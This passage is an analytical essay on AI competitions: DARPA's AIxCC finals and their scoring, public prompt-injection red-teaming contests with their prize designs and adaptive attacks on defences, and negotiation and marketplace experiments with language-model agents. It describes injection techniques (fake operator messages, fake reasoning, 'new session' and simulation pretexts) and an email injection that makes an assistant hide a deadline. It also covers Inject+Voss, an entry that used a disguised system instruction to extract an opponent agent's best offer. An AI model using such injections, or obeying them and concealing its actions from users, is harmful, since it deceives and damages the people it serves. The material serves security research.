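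It also let teams hurt one another indirectly. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) pointed out that a team's proofs could defeat rivals' patches and lower the rivals' accuracy. An extra proof carried no accuracy penalty, but it replaced the team's earlier proof for scoring, so a team that submitted one late could lose up to 1 point. A rival whose patch failed the new test would lose at least 3. *SoK* found no team that pursued this strategy. All seven filtered out duplicates and submitted each new proof as soon as they had it. Sock puppets would have had more reason to try the strategy, since they wouldn't have cared about their own scores.

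DARPA also added rehearsals. The organisers ran several internal rounds from January to March 2025 and then three unscored rounds with the finalists in April, May and June. The three rounds grew in size and used the conditions of the final, including a ban on touching the systems while they ran. The organisers and finalists found some of the faults that would otherwise have affected the scored round, but missed others.

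The third repair was to build the final on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects by fuzzing. Preparing each project for the semifinal had taken a lot of engineering, whereas OSS-Fuzz supplied harnesses and a standard way to build the software. Teams could also prepare for this format, and five of them collected existing test inputs from public sources before the final. But some systems relied so heavily on the standard setup that they broke on projects that departed from it, such as the document library PDFBox, which downloaded its own fuzzing tool.

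Because the contest used real software, anyone could also compare a project with its public version to see what the organisers had changed. DARPA banned this, along with attempts to recognise the organisers' coding style. In tasks based on a recent change, the size of the change was another clue. Changes with a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. An entrant who noticed could have largely ignored the long changes. There is no sign that anyone did, but organisers can remove such a clue by making the two kinds of task similar in size.

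### What the scoreboard hid

| Team | Final score | Points lost to inaccuracy | Accurate patches | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team Atlanta** | 392.8 | 0.4 | 84% | $103,300 |
| **Trail of Bits** | 219.4 | 0.6 | 79% | $39,600 |
| **Theori** | 210.7 | 16.3 | 32% | $31,800 |
| **Fuzzing Brain** | 153.7 | 13.5 | 23% | $75,400 |
| **Shellphish** | 135.9 | 0.1 | 100% | $57,800 |
| **42-b3yond-6ug** | 105.0 | 0.3 | 75% | $39,800 |
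| **Lacrosse** | 9.6 | 1.1 | 33% | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta's score was nearly 80% higher than the runner-up's, but much of that lead came from its system continuing to run. The organisers released the projects in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's showed none after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. Team Atlanta said its greatest challenge was balancing innovation with stability.

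The Java results allow a fairer comparison, because the organisers released all but one of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Team Atlanta scored 122.1 points on Java and Theori 106.3, a lead of 15%, compared with 86% overall. The Java scores are still an imperfect measure of ability, because Team Atlanta's system failed on every task from the Java document library POI, and the Java projects contained only 23 of the 63 planted flaws.

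Smaller faults also affected the ranking. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proofs, second only to Team Atlanta, but 14.2 for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Wireshark's 47 harnesses, at 455 megabytes each, filled the disks of some systems. One flaw crashed the software only on the second run, so systems that tested each proof once threw away correct ones.

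To see how difficult the tasks were, *SoK* tested basic tools on them. An ordinary fuzzer running on many processors found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). For repairs, *SoK* tested the general coding agent Claude Code and a simple patching agent, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code repaired 33 flaws and the patching agent 31, and together they repaired 36 different flaws. The finalists repaired 27 of those 36 and 16 others, which matches the total of 43 that DARPA reported.

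The researchers concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They ran the fuzzer only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, gave the patching agents a working proof each time, and allowed each tool three attempts. A contestant had to find the right harness, produce its own proof and divide its computing among many tasks. There is stronger evidence that the finalists' more advanced methods added something, since they found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, mostly using language models.

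Money doesn't seem to have been the main limit, since five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model budget. Team Atlanta spent $263 per point, Trail of Bits $181 and Theori $151, but these figures also depend on when each system stopped.

A ranking like this shows which system worked best unattended for six days. That is useful to someone who wants to install one, but it doesn't identify the best method of finding flaws, because a broken system and a weak method both score zero. Organisers could distinguish the two by repairing crashed entries after the contest and rerunning them on the tasks they missed, without changing the official result.

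### Advice for the next organisers

*SoK* recommends that organisers enter their own baseline systems, as the Diplomacy negotiation league did, and that they record what each system tried, its intermediate outputs and the state of its machines. DARPA used its logs mainly for live monitoring and scoring. Teams uploaded only some of their records, so the researchers often couldn't tell why a system had missed a flaw.

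The researchers also suggest a track with limited resources, since a volunteer maintainer can't spend hundreds of dollars on each task, and another for open models. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only one used them in the final, because prompting a commercial model was cheaper and more predictable. Future entrants could also build their own harnesses, work together or attack one another's patches. Such attacks would bring back part of the Cyber Grand Challenge, and results would again depend on how good the attackers are.

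Their most important recommendation for scoring is to find better ways to check whether patches are correct. The researchers read the patches from their two basic agents and found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Testing against every team's proofs catches a patch that blocks only one route to a crash, but it can't catch one that gives users the wrong colours in an image.

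### From the contest to real software

The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18, and *SoK* counts 25. Woeste describes in *Hack to the Future* how outside engineers later reproduced 27 candidate issues before reporting them to maintainers. Developers had already fixed some of these, and the projects didn't consider others security problems. According to POI's documentation, for example, users should expect any type of exception when processing documents, so the project doesn't consider an input that merely causes one a flaw. The contest, however, had awarded points for any reproducible crash.

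DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Maintainers' responses are better evidence than the teams' own counts. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain found 62 flaws in 26 projects after the contest, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, of which nine were fixed and eight more confirmed. These totals may overlap with the 83 flaws found for DARPA's offer.

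All seven teams released their code, as the rules required, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems as largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that DARPA had since shut down. Trail of Bits, however, had said that anyone could run its system, Buttercup, on a laptop. Chin and colleagues were also promoting their own alternative, a framework for running and combining parts of the finalists' systems. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted the framework in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). An organiser who wants others to use the entries could require each team to show, before it receives its prize, that its system runs on an ordinary computer.

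Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Trail of Bits worked with the US health department on medical devices, but had to build an entirely new system because the devices' software came as machine code. In September 2026 DARPA chose Xint.io, named after Theori's system, to look for flaws in messaging applications used by the military, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026). This is some evidence that the technology is useful, although DARPA had also run the contest.

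Newer models have made the 2025 scores a poor guide to what AI can find. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and generated patches for them for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw would let someone with ordinary access to a computer gain greater control of it. Earlier that year, some finalists had told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools were a cheaper alternative to the big companies' models. The competition's 63 planted flaws would no longer be much of a test for either the finalists' tools or those models.

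Repairing flaws correctly has proved harder. Diecks reports that Team Atlanta's researchers reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing all automatic checks. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in research that began in May 2026. Both models rarely closed every route to a flaw without changing the software's behaviour. The researchers deliberately picked complex flaws, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary ones. Some of the bad patches passed the tests, so a contest that relied only on automatic tests would have given them full marks.

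## Public contests to attack AI agents, 2023 to 2026

DARPA's contests were about flaws in ordinary software. Language-model agents have a further weakness because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text to that stream to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into a chat with the agent (a direct injection) or hide it in an email, web page or file that the agent will read later (an indirect injection).

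A prompt injection can make a chatbot say something it shouldn't, but it can also make an agent with tools take actions its user never authorised. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Because the assistant has permission to manage the inbox, nothing blocks these actions, and the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. If the assistant could also make payments, the attacker could try to steal the user's money in the same way.

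Attackers often disguise their text as a message from the system's operator, or as the model's own reasoning, so that the decision seems already made. Others pretend that a new session has started under different rules, or present the harmful action as a step the user's task requires. These techniques require no programming, so organisers can open a contest to almost anyone.

In the 2023 HackAPrompt contest, people tried to trick language models into producing forbidden text. In a capture-the-flag contest at the SaTML security conference in 2024, teams wrote defences to protect a secret and then tried to extract one another's secrets. From December 2024 to February 2025, Microsoft let people attack an email assistant protected by several defences. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on that contest, reports 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants.

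### The 2025 challenge

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's 44 scenarios, each of which had an agent, simulated tools and a rule that participants tried to make the agent break. One agent acted as a medical clerk, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's records. Another screened job applications, and participants hid text in a weak candidate's résumé so that the agent would score it at least 8 out of 10.

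The organisers hid the models' names and disqualified people who tried to identify the models. They also released new scenarios every week for four weeks, which gave latecomers a chance to win prizes.

Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000, or one in 29, succeeded. They succeeded many times against every model. According to Gray Swan (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning resisted attacks best, with one success per 68 chats, and Llama 3.3 70B resisted them worst, with one per 15.

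Indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Both figures are above the overall rate of one in 29, so Zou and colleagues must have calculated them on a different basis. The large gap between them still suggests that agents are much easier to attack through the material they read than through direct prompts.

### The contests that followed

Gray Swan's next contest on indirect injection lasted three weeks and offered $40,000. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 newer models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a trial round is excluded, they succeeded at least once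 against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The attackers had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to turn off their extra safety filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single message. That seems too strong, because the rates average over participants of very different skill. About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity, and the best of them presumably succeeded more often than average.

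Other organisers have set different tasks. In Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, which ran in November and December 2025 with $100,000 in prizes, participants used coding agents to break into computer networks. Lambda, a cloud company, and the University of California, Berkeley ran the AgentBeats Security Arena, which produced 1,433 winning attacks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that many of these attacks did not depend on the agent's job. Much the same trick got a fake executive approval past an expenses agent and made a supply agent order 50 times too much stock. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced another contest in August 2026, also with $100,000 in prizes.

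### Bigger models were not reliably safer

The 2025 challenge included several pairs of related models that differed in size or in how long they reasoned before answering.

| Smaller model or less reasoning | Attack success | Larger model or more reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 2.41% | **GPT-4.5** | 2.58% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 6.49% | **Llama 3.1 405B** | 5.89% |
| **o3-mini** | 4.23% | **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 4.75% |
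| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 1.61% | **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning** | 1.47% |

How a company trains its models seems to matter more than their size. The largest gap in the table is between Claude and Llama. Attackers did slightly better against GPT-4.5 than against GPT-4o, even though Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size. In the later contest, models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models this could easily have been chance.

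Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An organiser who collects reference attacks from weak models could therefore make a strong model look invulnerable.

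One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, telling the agent each time that it was in a simulation. Together, the attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Companies that use different models may therefore still be vulnerable to the same attack.

### What the prizes paid for

Unlike the Go and poker tournaments, these contests pay people to look for an agent's worst failures. The prize rules partly determine which failures they find. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided its $171,800 in prize money as follows.

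| Prize | Total |
|---|---|
| **Most successes, by week and overall** | $86,000 |
| **A share for each success** | $45,000 |
| **First to break all of a week's scenarios on one model** | $25,800 |
| **Most harmless requests that agents wrongly refused** | $10,000 |
| **First success by a newcomer** | $5,000 |

Participants could get credit only once for each combination of model and scenario, so they couldn't earn more by submitting small variations of an attack against the same target. They could still reuse the attack on other combinations. In the rules' example, each success is worth $5. At that rate, an old attack that works on 20 more combinations earns $100, while a new method that breaks one very difficult combination earns $5. The prize for being first rewarded work on difficult models, but someone who broke eight of a week's nine scenarios got nothing from it.

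The top five participants all finished with 924 successes and were ranked by speed, so their order does not show who was the best attacker. They had probably broken every combination available to them. The full number would be 22 × 44 = 968, but two models joined late.

Microsoft offered $10,000 in its email contest. It gave extra points for early solutions and for levels that few teams solved, according to its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). An organiser could also reward rare solutions by giving each target its own prize pool, split equally among the people who break it. Suppose the prizes total $2,000, and 100 people break an easy target while two break a hard one. If every success earns the same amount, each is worth about $20. If each target has its own $1,000 pool, breaking the easy one earns $10 and breaking the hard one earns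 $500.

But separate pools also make duplicate accounts more profitable. If one of the two people who broke the hard target submits the attack again from a second account, that person gets two of three shares, or $667. Gray Swan allowed only one registration per person and banned participants from sharing attacks until 30 days after the contest. It also banned automated tools, so its results are weak evidence about attackers who use AI to write thousands of messages.

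Two smaller contests tried to reward quality. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave a successful attack 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and paid $200 for the shortest attack on each challenge. They wanted to encourage innovation, but an entrant could also win by shortening a familiar attack, and a short attack isn't necessarily more dangerous. At the DEF CON conference, Gray Swan let judges award four prizes of $250 for the most interesting attacks. Judging rewards new methods more directly, but it depends on the judges' taste and would be hard to apply to thousands of entries.

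The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses people found. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, but an attack that differed by one character still counted as new.

### Fooling the judge instead of the agent

In the 2025 challenge, attacks were judged by a program that checked the agent's actions, by three language models that voted on the conversation, or by both. Participants whose attacks failed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute.

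Some participants satisfied the judge without really breaking the rule. One agent was forbidden to speak French, so a participant asked it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times to meet the minimum length. Participants had to get another agent to overcharge for insulin while knowing that this was wrong. One told it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so a price ten times as high seemed fair.

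Zou and colleagues found these cases by reading a sample of the successful attacks. Appeals would not have caught them, because participants had no reason to contest a success they didn't deserve. Some of the 62,000 successes are therefore false, though nobody knows how many. An organiser could check a random sample of successes during the contest, or let the makers of the agents appeal too.

Automated attackers also exploit judges. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacking program had to make a model produce a particular phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score but showed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

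Scoring in the later Gray Swan contest relied more on the agents' actions. In 39 of its 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call or change. In most of these, a language model also judged whether the agent's reply hid what had happened. Faking a tool call is harder than misleading a model that reads a conversation, so organizers of a contest that involves payments should first check whether the money moved.

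### From contest to benchmark

Zou and colleagues turned the 2025 results into a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming). They used a stricter judge to remove doubtful successes, then selected up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. Most of the 19 models they tested had failed in nearly every scenario after ten attempts at each.

They planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. For the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios but only 95 of the attacks, which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

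However, the companies whose models are on the leaderboard can see much of the data. Gray Swan gave all the attacks from the 2025 challenge to the AI companies that sponsored it. After the later contest, each partner company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American governments received everything. Sharing the attacks helps companies fix their models, which is the contests' main purpose, but a sponsor's good score may partly reflect fixes for those same attacks.

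Newer models score much better. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers got past Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The observed 63% suggests that the model resists some attacks almost completely and is much weaker against others, so the average success rate is a poor predictor of how well a particular attack will work.

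By August 2026, Claude models had nearly perfect scores on ART, and Anthropic had replaced it with a benchmark based on indirect injections. TechFeed reports that the new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. These figures can't be compared directly with Opus 4.5's because the attacks are different. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the new benchmark.

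### When the attacker adapts

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to do office tasks and reads text that contains injected instructions. Its set of attacks is fixed. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether defences that do well against fixed attacks also stop attackers who adapt to the defences.

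The researchers attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. For most of the AgentDojo tests, they ran a program in a loop. One language model wrote a batch of attacks, the program tried them on the defended agent, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model then used the most promising attempts to write the next batch.

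| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotlighting** | Marks which text the agent should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| **Prompt sandwiching** | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| **MetaSecAlign** | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from an injection. The program beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence. When the researchers added a description, the program wrote attacks that told the agent to ignore them during a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

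More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in the researchers' $20,000 contest, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of these challenges, the program succeeded in 69% of cases. The contest's success rates per attempt are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of attempts worked without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to fool. Participants may have practised on the unprotected version first, or better attackers may have chosen the harder challenge.

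Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all, so their results don't show how much effort it takes to break one. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

Their results also don't cover every kind of defence, since all 12 were designed to detect malicious text or make the model resist it. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text from determining which tools it uses. For instance, an agent that can pay only approved suppliers can't send money to a stranger, even if an injection makes it try.

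Companies that build agents have responded partly by running their own tests with adaptive attackers. VentureBeat reports that one such attacker beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. The newer benchmark's fixed attacks beat the same model only 0.5% of the time. The tasks differ, but the gap is in the direction Nasr and colleagues would predict. In a browser, attackers succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards.

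Anthropic then reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the agent will meet, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% (0.977^129 is about 5%), and attackers don't choose scenarios at random. OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

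The US government's AI standards centre, CAISI, supports public contests because contestants adapt their attacks, as real attackers do. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, it recommends them for testing models that already resist known attacks. Contests can supplement a benchmark but are too slow and expensive to replace it, since developers need a test they can repeat after every change.

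### A target that never fights back

In Gray Swan's contests, people attack an agent that doesn't change. It can't remember an attacker from one conversation to the next, warn other agents, or refuse to deal with someone who has tried to cheat it. An attacker whose attempt fails loses only time.

The number of attempts allowed matters because most attempts fail. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-68 chance of succeeding, the rate for the strongest model in the 2025 challenge. An attacker who can try 200 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent stops dealing with the attacker after five failures, the chance is 7%. Real attackers learn from their failures and may return under another name, so the cutoff would protect the agent less than this, but a contest with unlimited attempts can't measure its effect at all.

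The interests of the agents in these contests also don't conflict. The agents don't bargain, and they can't collude to keep prices high or share the proceeds of an attack. The organisers count an attack as successful only when an agent breaks a specified rule. A seller who persuades a buyer's agent to pay twice the usual price may not have broken any rule. Studying this kind of manipulation requires experiments in which agents trade with each other.

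## Language-model agents that bargain and trade, 2023 to 2026

An agent that buys or sells for its owner will often deal with agents it has not encountered before. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities ran two contests to test how well agents cooperate in such cases.

### Unfamiliar partners

The first, the 2023 Melting Pot contest, was for programs that had mostly learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents that train together can overfit to one another's behaviour and seem to improve while becoming useless with anyone else. The test software, also called *Melting Pot*, was meant to avoid this problem, so the organisers put copies of each entry into a world with other programs that the entry's designers had never seen.

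*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 teams took part. In the last of three phases, the organisers tested the entries in 51 scenarios that entrants couldn't practise on. An entry's score was the average return of its copies, rescaled so that 0 matched the worst of the organisers' baseline programs and 1 matched the best.

The held-out scenarios had new partners, but entrants already knew the worlds. The winning team used hand-written rules tailored to particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues also estimated each entry's social abilities from its results and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation. Some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating. These estimates depend on how the researchers labelled the scenarios, but together with the winner's method they suggest that the contest partly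 rewarded knowledge of the worlds.

The 2024 Concordia contest placed language-model agents in stories told in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings. In one, fruit merchants haggled over prices. In another, workers could force their boss to raise wages if enough of them went on strike, but each could earn more that day by going to work. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2. Teams wrote only the code around the model, so none could win by paying for a better one.

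In "resident" scenarios, most players were copies of the entry and the rest were characters written by the organisers. In "visitor" scenarios, the entry was in the minority and had to fit in with the others. An agent that cooperated only with its own copies, as Southampton's prisoner's dilemma programs did, could do well as a resident and badly as a visitor.

Entrants first practised on public scenarios and received their scores. The organisers then rated the final entries in 14 held-out scenarios with different places, times and partners. The best entries played one another to decide the winner. The average entry scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging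 antisocial behaviour.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice phase than on the held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues think overfitting may be the reason. But some of the held-out scenarios had uncooperative partners, so they may have been harder. Running the same baseline agent in both phases would help separate the effects of overfitting and difficulty. If the baseline fell from 0.60 to 0.50 and an entry fell from 0.70 to 0.45, harder scenarios would probably explain about 0.10 of the entry's drop, and overfitting could explain the other 0.15.

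Lower scores also don't prove that the ranking changed, because every entry might have lost about the same amount. The top three entries stayed on top under every ranking method Smith and colleagues tried. That makes the final result more credible, but it doesn't show whether the practice leaderboard predicted it.

### Negotiating by prompt

In February 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a negotiation competition that required no programming. Each entry was a prompt, which is written instructions for a language model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

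Participants practised by haggling over a lamp, then saw how their prompts did in an unannounced negotiation for a table. Before the final, they could also practise on a rental contract. The final was a round robin with three tasks: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The rental and the job offer had several terms, so each side could concede the terms that mattered less to it.

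The organisers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, how quickly they agreed and what impression the agent left on its counterpart. For the last measure, the opposing agent answered a questionnaire designed for people. There is some evidence that these answers are meaningful, because people negotiated with the agents in a separate part of the competition and their ratings were moderately correlated with those of the agents (0.54).

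To study style, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points per negotiation, although fewer per deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and earns 50 points per deal, while a cold agent reaches one 60% of the time and earns 60. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the cold one 36.

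Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but created less joint value. Comparisons of completed deals need care because a warm agent may reach agreements with difficult opponents that would have walked away from any other agent, and those deals will tend to be poor.

Some of the best agents combined the two styles. MIT Sloan describes one called Therapist 2.0, whose prompt told it to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well on all the measures of value and impression. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, was told to use ruthless tactics and struggled to claim value because so many opponents walked away.

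Vaccaro and colleagues compare the success of warm agents with Axelrod's finding that nice programs did well. The comparison is limited because Axelrod's programs met the same opponent over many rounds, so being nice could bring later gains. The MIT negotiations were single encounters, in which an agent that was treated badly could only refuse the deal. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and needs a deal.

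The researchers also didn't assign the prompts at random. People who thought to ask for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. A stronger test would add or remove the warm sentences in the same prompt and replay it against the same opponents, preferably on several models.

### The agent that asked for its opponent's best offer

An entry called Inject+Voss attacked the opposing model, which won it first place for value claimed. It used a prompt injection disguised as a system instruction to ask the other agent for three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Then, whenever the opponent offered less than it had revealed, Inject+Voss replied, "How am I supposed to do that?", a line borrowed from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss.

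In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas, who works for Pactum, which sells AI negotiation software, writes that opponents tended to stick to offers they had disclosed. He also learned that the competition's software passed all negotiation messages to the models as ordinary user messages with role labels. That may have made a fake instruction harder to tell from a real one, in which case the attack succeeded partly because of how the software was built.

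The organisers let the result stand and gave Inject+Voss first place in the "Most Value Claimed" category. But their overall ranking also counted the impression an agent left, and Inject+Voss was in the bottom 4% on that measure. The overall winner, NegoMate, planned each negotiation step by step in advance and had instructions to hide its plans from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for impression.

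The overall ranking therefore penalised this attack, but only because the victims rated the experience badly. Repeating "How am I supposed to do that?" may have annoyed them more than the injection did. An agent that stole the same information but thanked its opponent warmly might have scored well on every measure. To measure security, the organisers would have had to count how often each agent gave away its private limit.

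Later models bargain much better than GPT-4o-mini. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on cases from business-school courses, reports that several language-model agents match or exceed top business students. It also argues that matches between agents are harder to game than a fixed exam. Matches become more difficult as opponents improve, but Inject+Voss came first in a category of such a contest with a trick that any entrant could have copied.

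### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Microsoft released in October 2025, lets agents search for partners and pay, which the two-sided MIT negotiations did not. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In the paper of the same name, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the market with up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another.

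A customer might want certain dishes and a restaurant with live music. The result of a purchase was

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the purchase met all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable meal was worth $40, so buying one for $18 gave a utility of 22. Buying a $15 meal at a restaurant without live music gave −15.

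With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than they would have by simply picking the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes, because they asked about things that weren't on the menu. When the software gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

Showing the agents more restaurants made them choose worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned.

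Bansal and colleagues also let a business put manipulative text in its description. Some versions used fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained prompt injections, including one with a claim that the competitors were under FBI investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attacks, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business with the injection. Text adapted to a particular model might have worked better than these reference attacks.

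The models' largest bias, which appeared without any manipulation, was toward the first offer they received. All of them strongly preferred it, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some tests. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. Taking the first acceptable offer becomes expensive for a customer when a better one arrives soon after.

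This bias would also distort a tournament. The auction rules of the 2000 travel-agent game favored late bids, whereas sellers in Microsoft's market gain from replying fast because of how the buyers behave. A seller running on a small, quick model could beat one with better prices, and an entrant could lose because its server was slow.

The market was static and its agents learned nothing from earlier purchases, so a restaurant that lied about an award lost no future customers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

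### Rival vending machines

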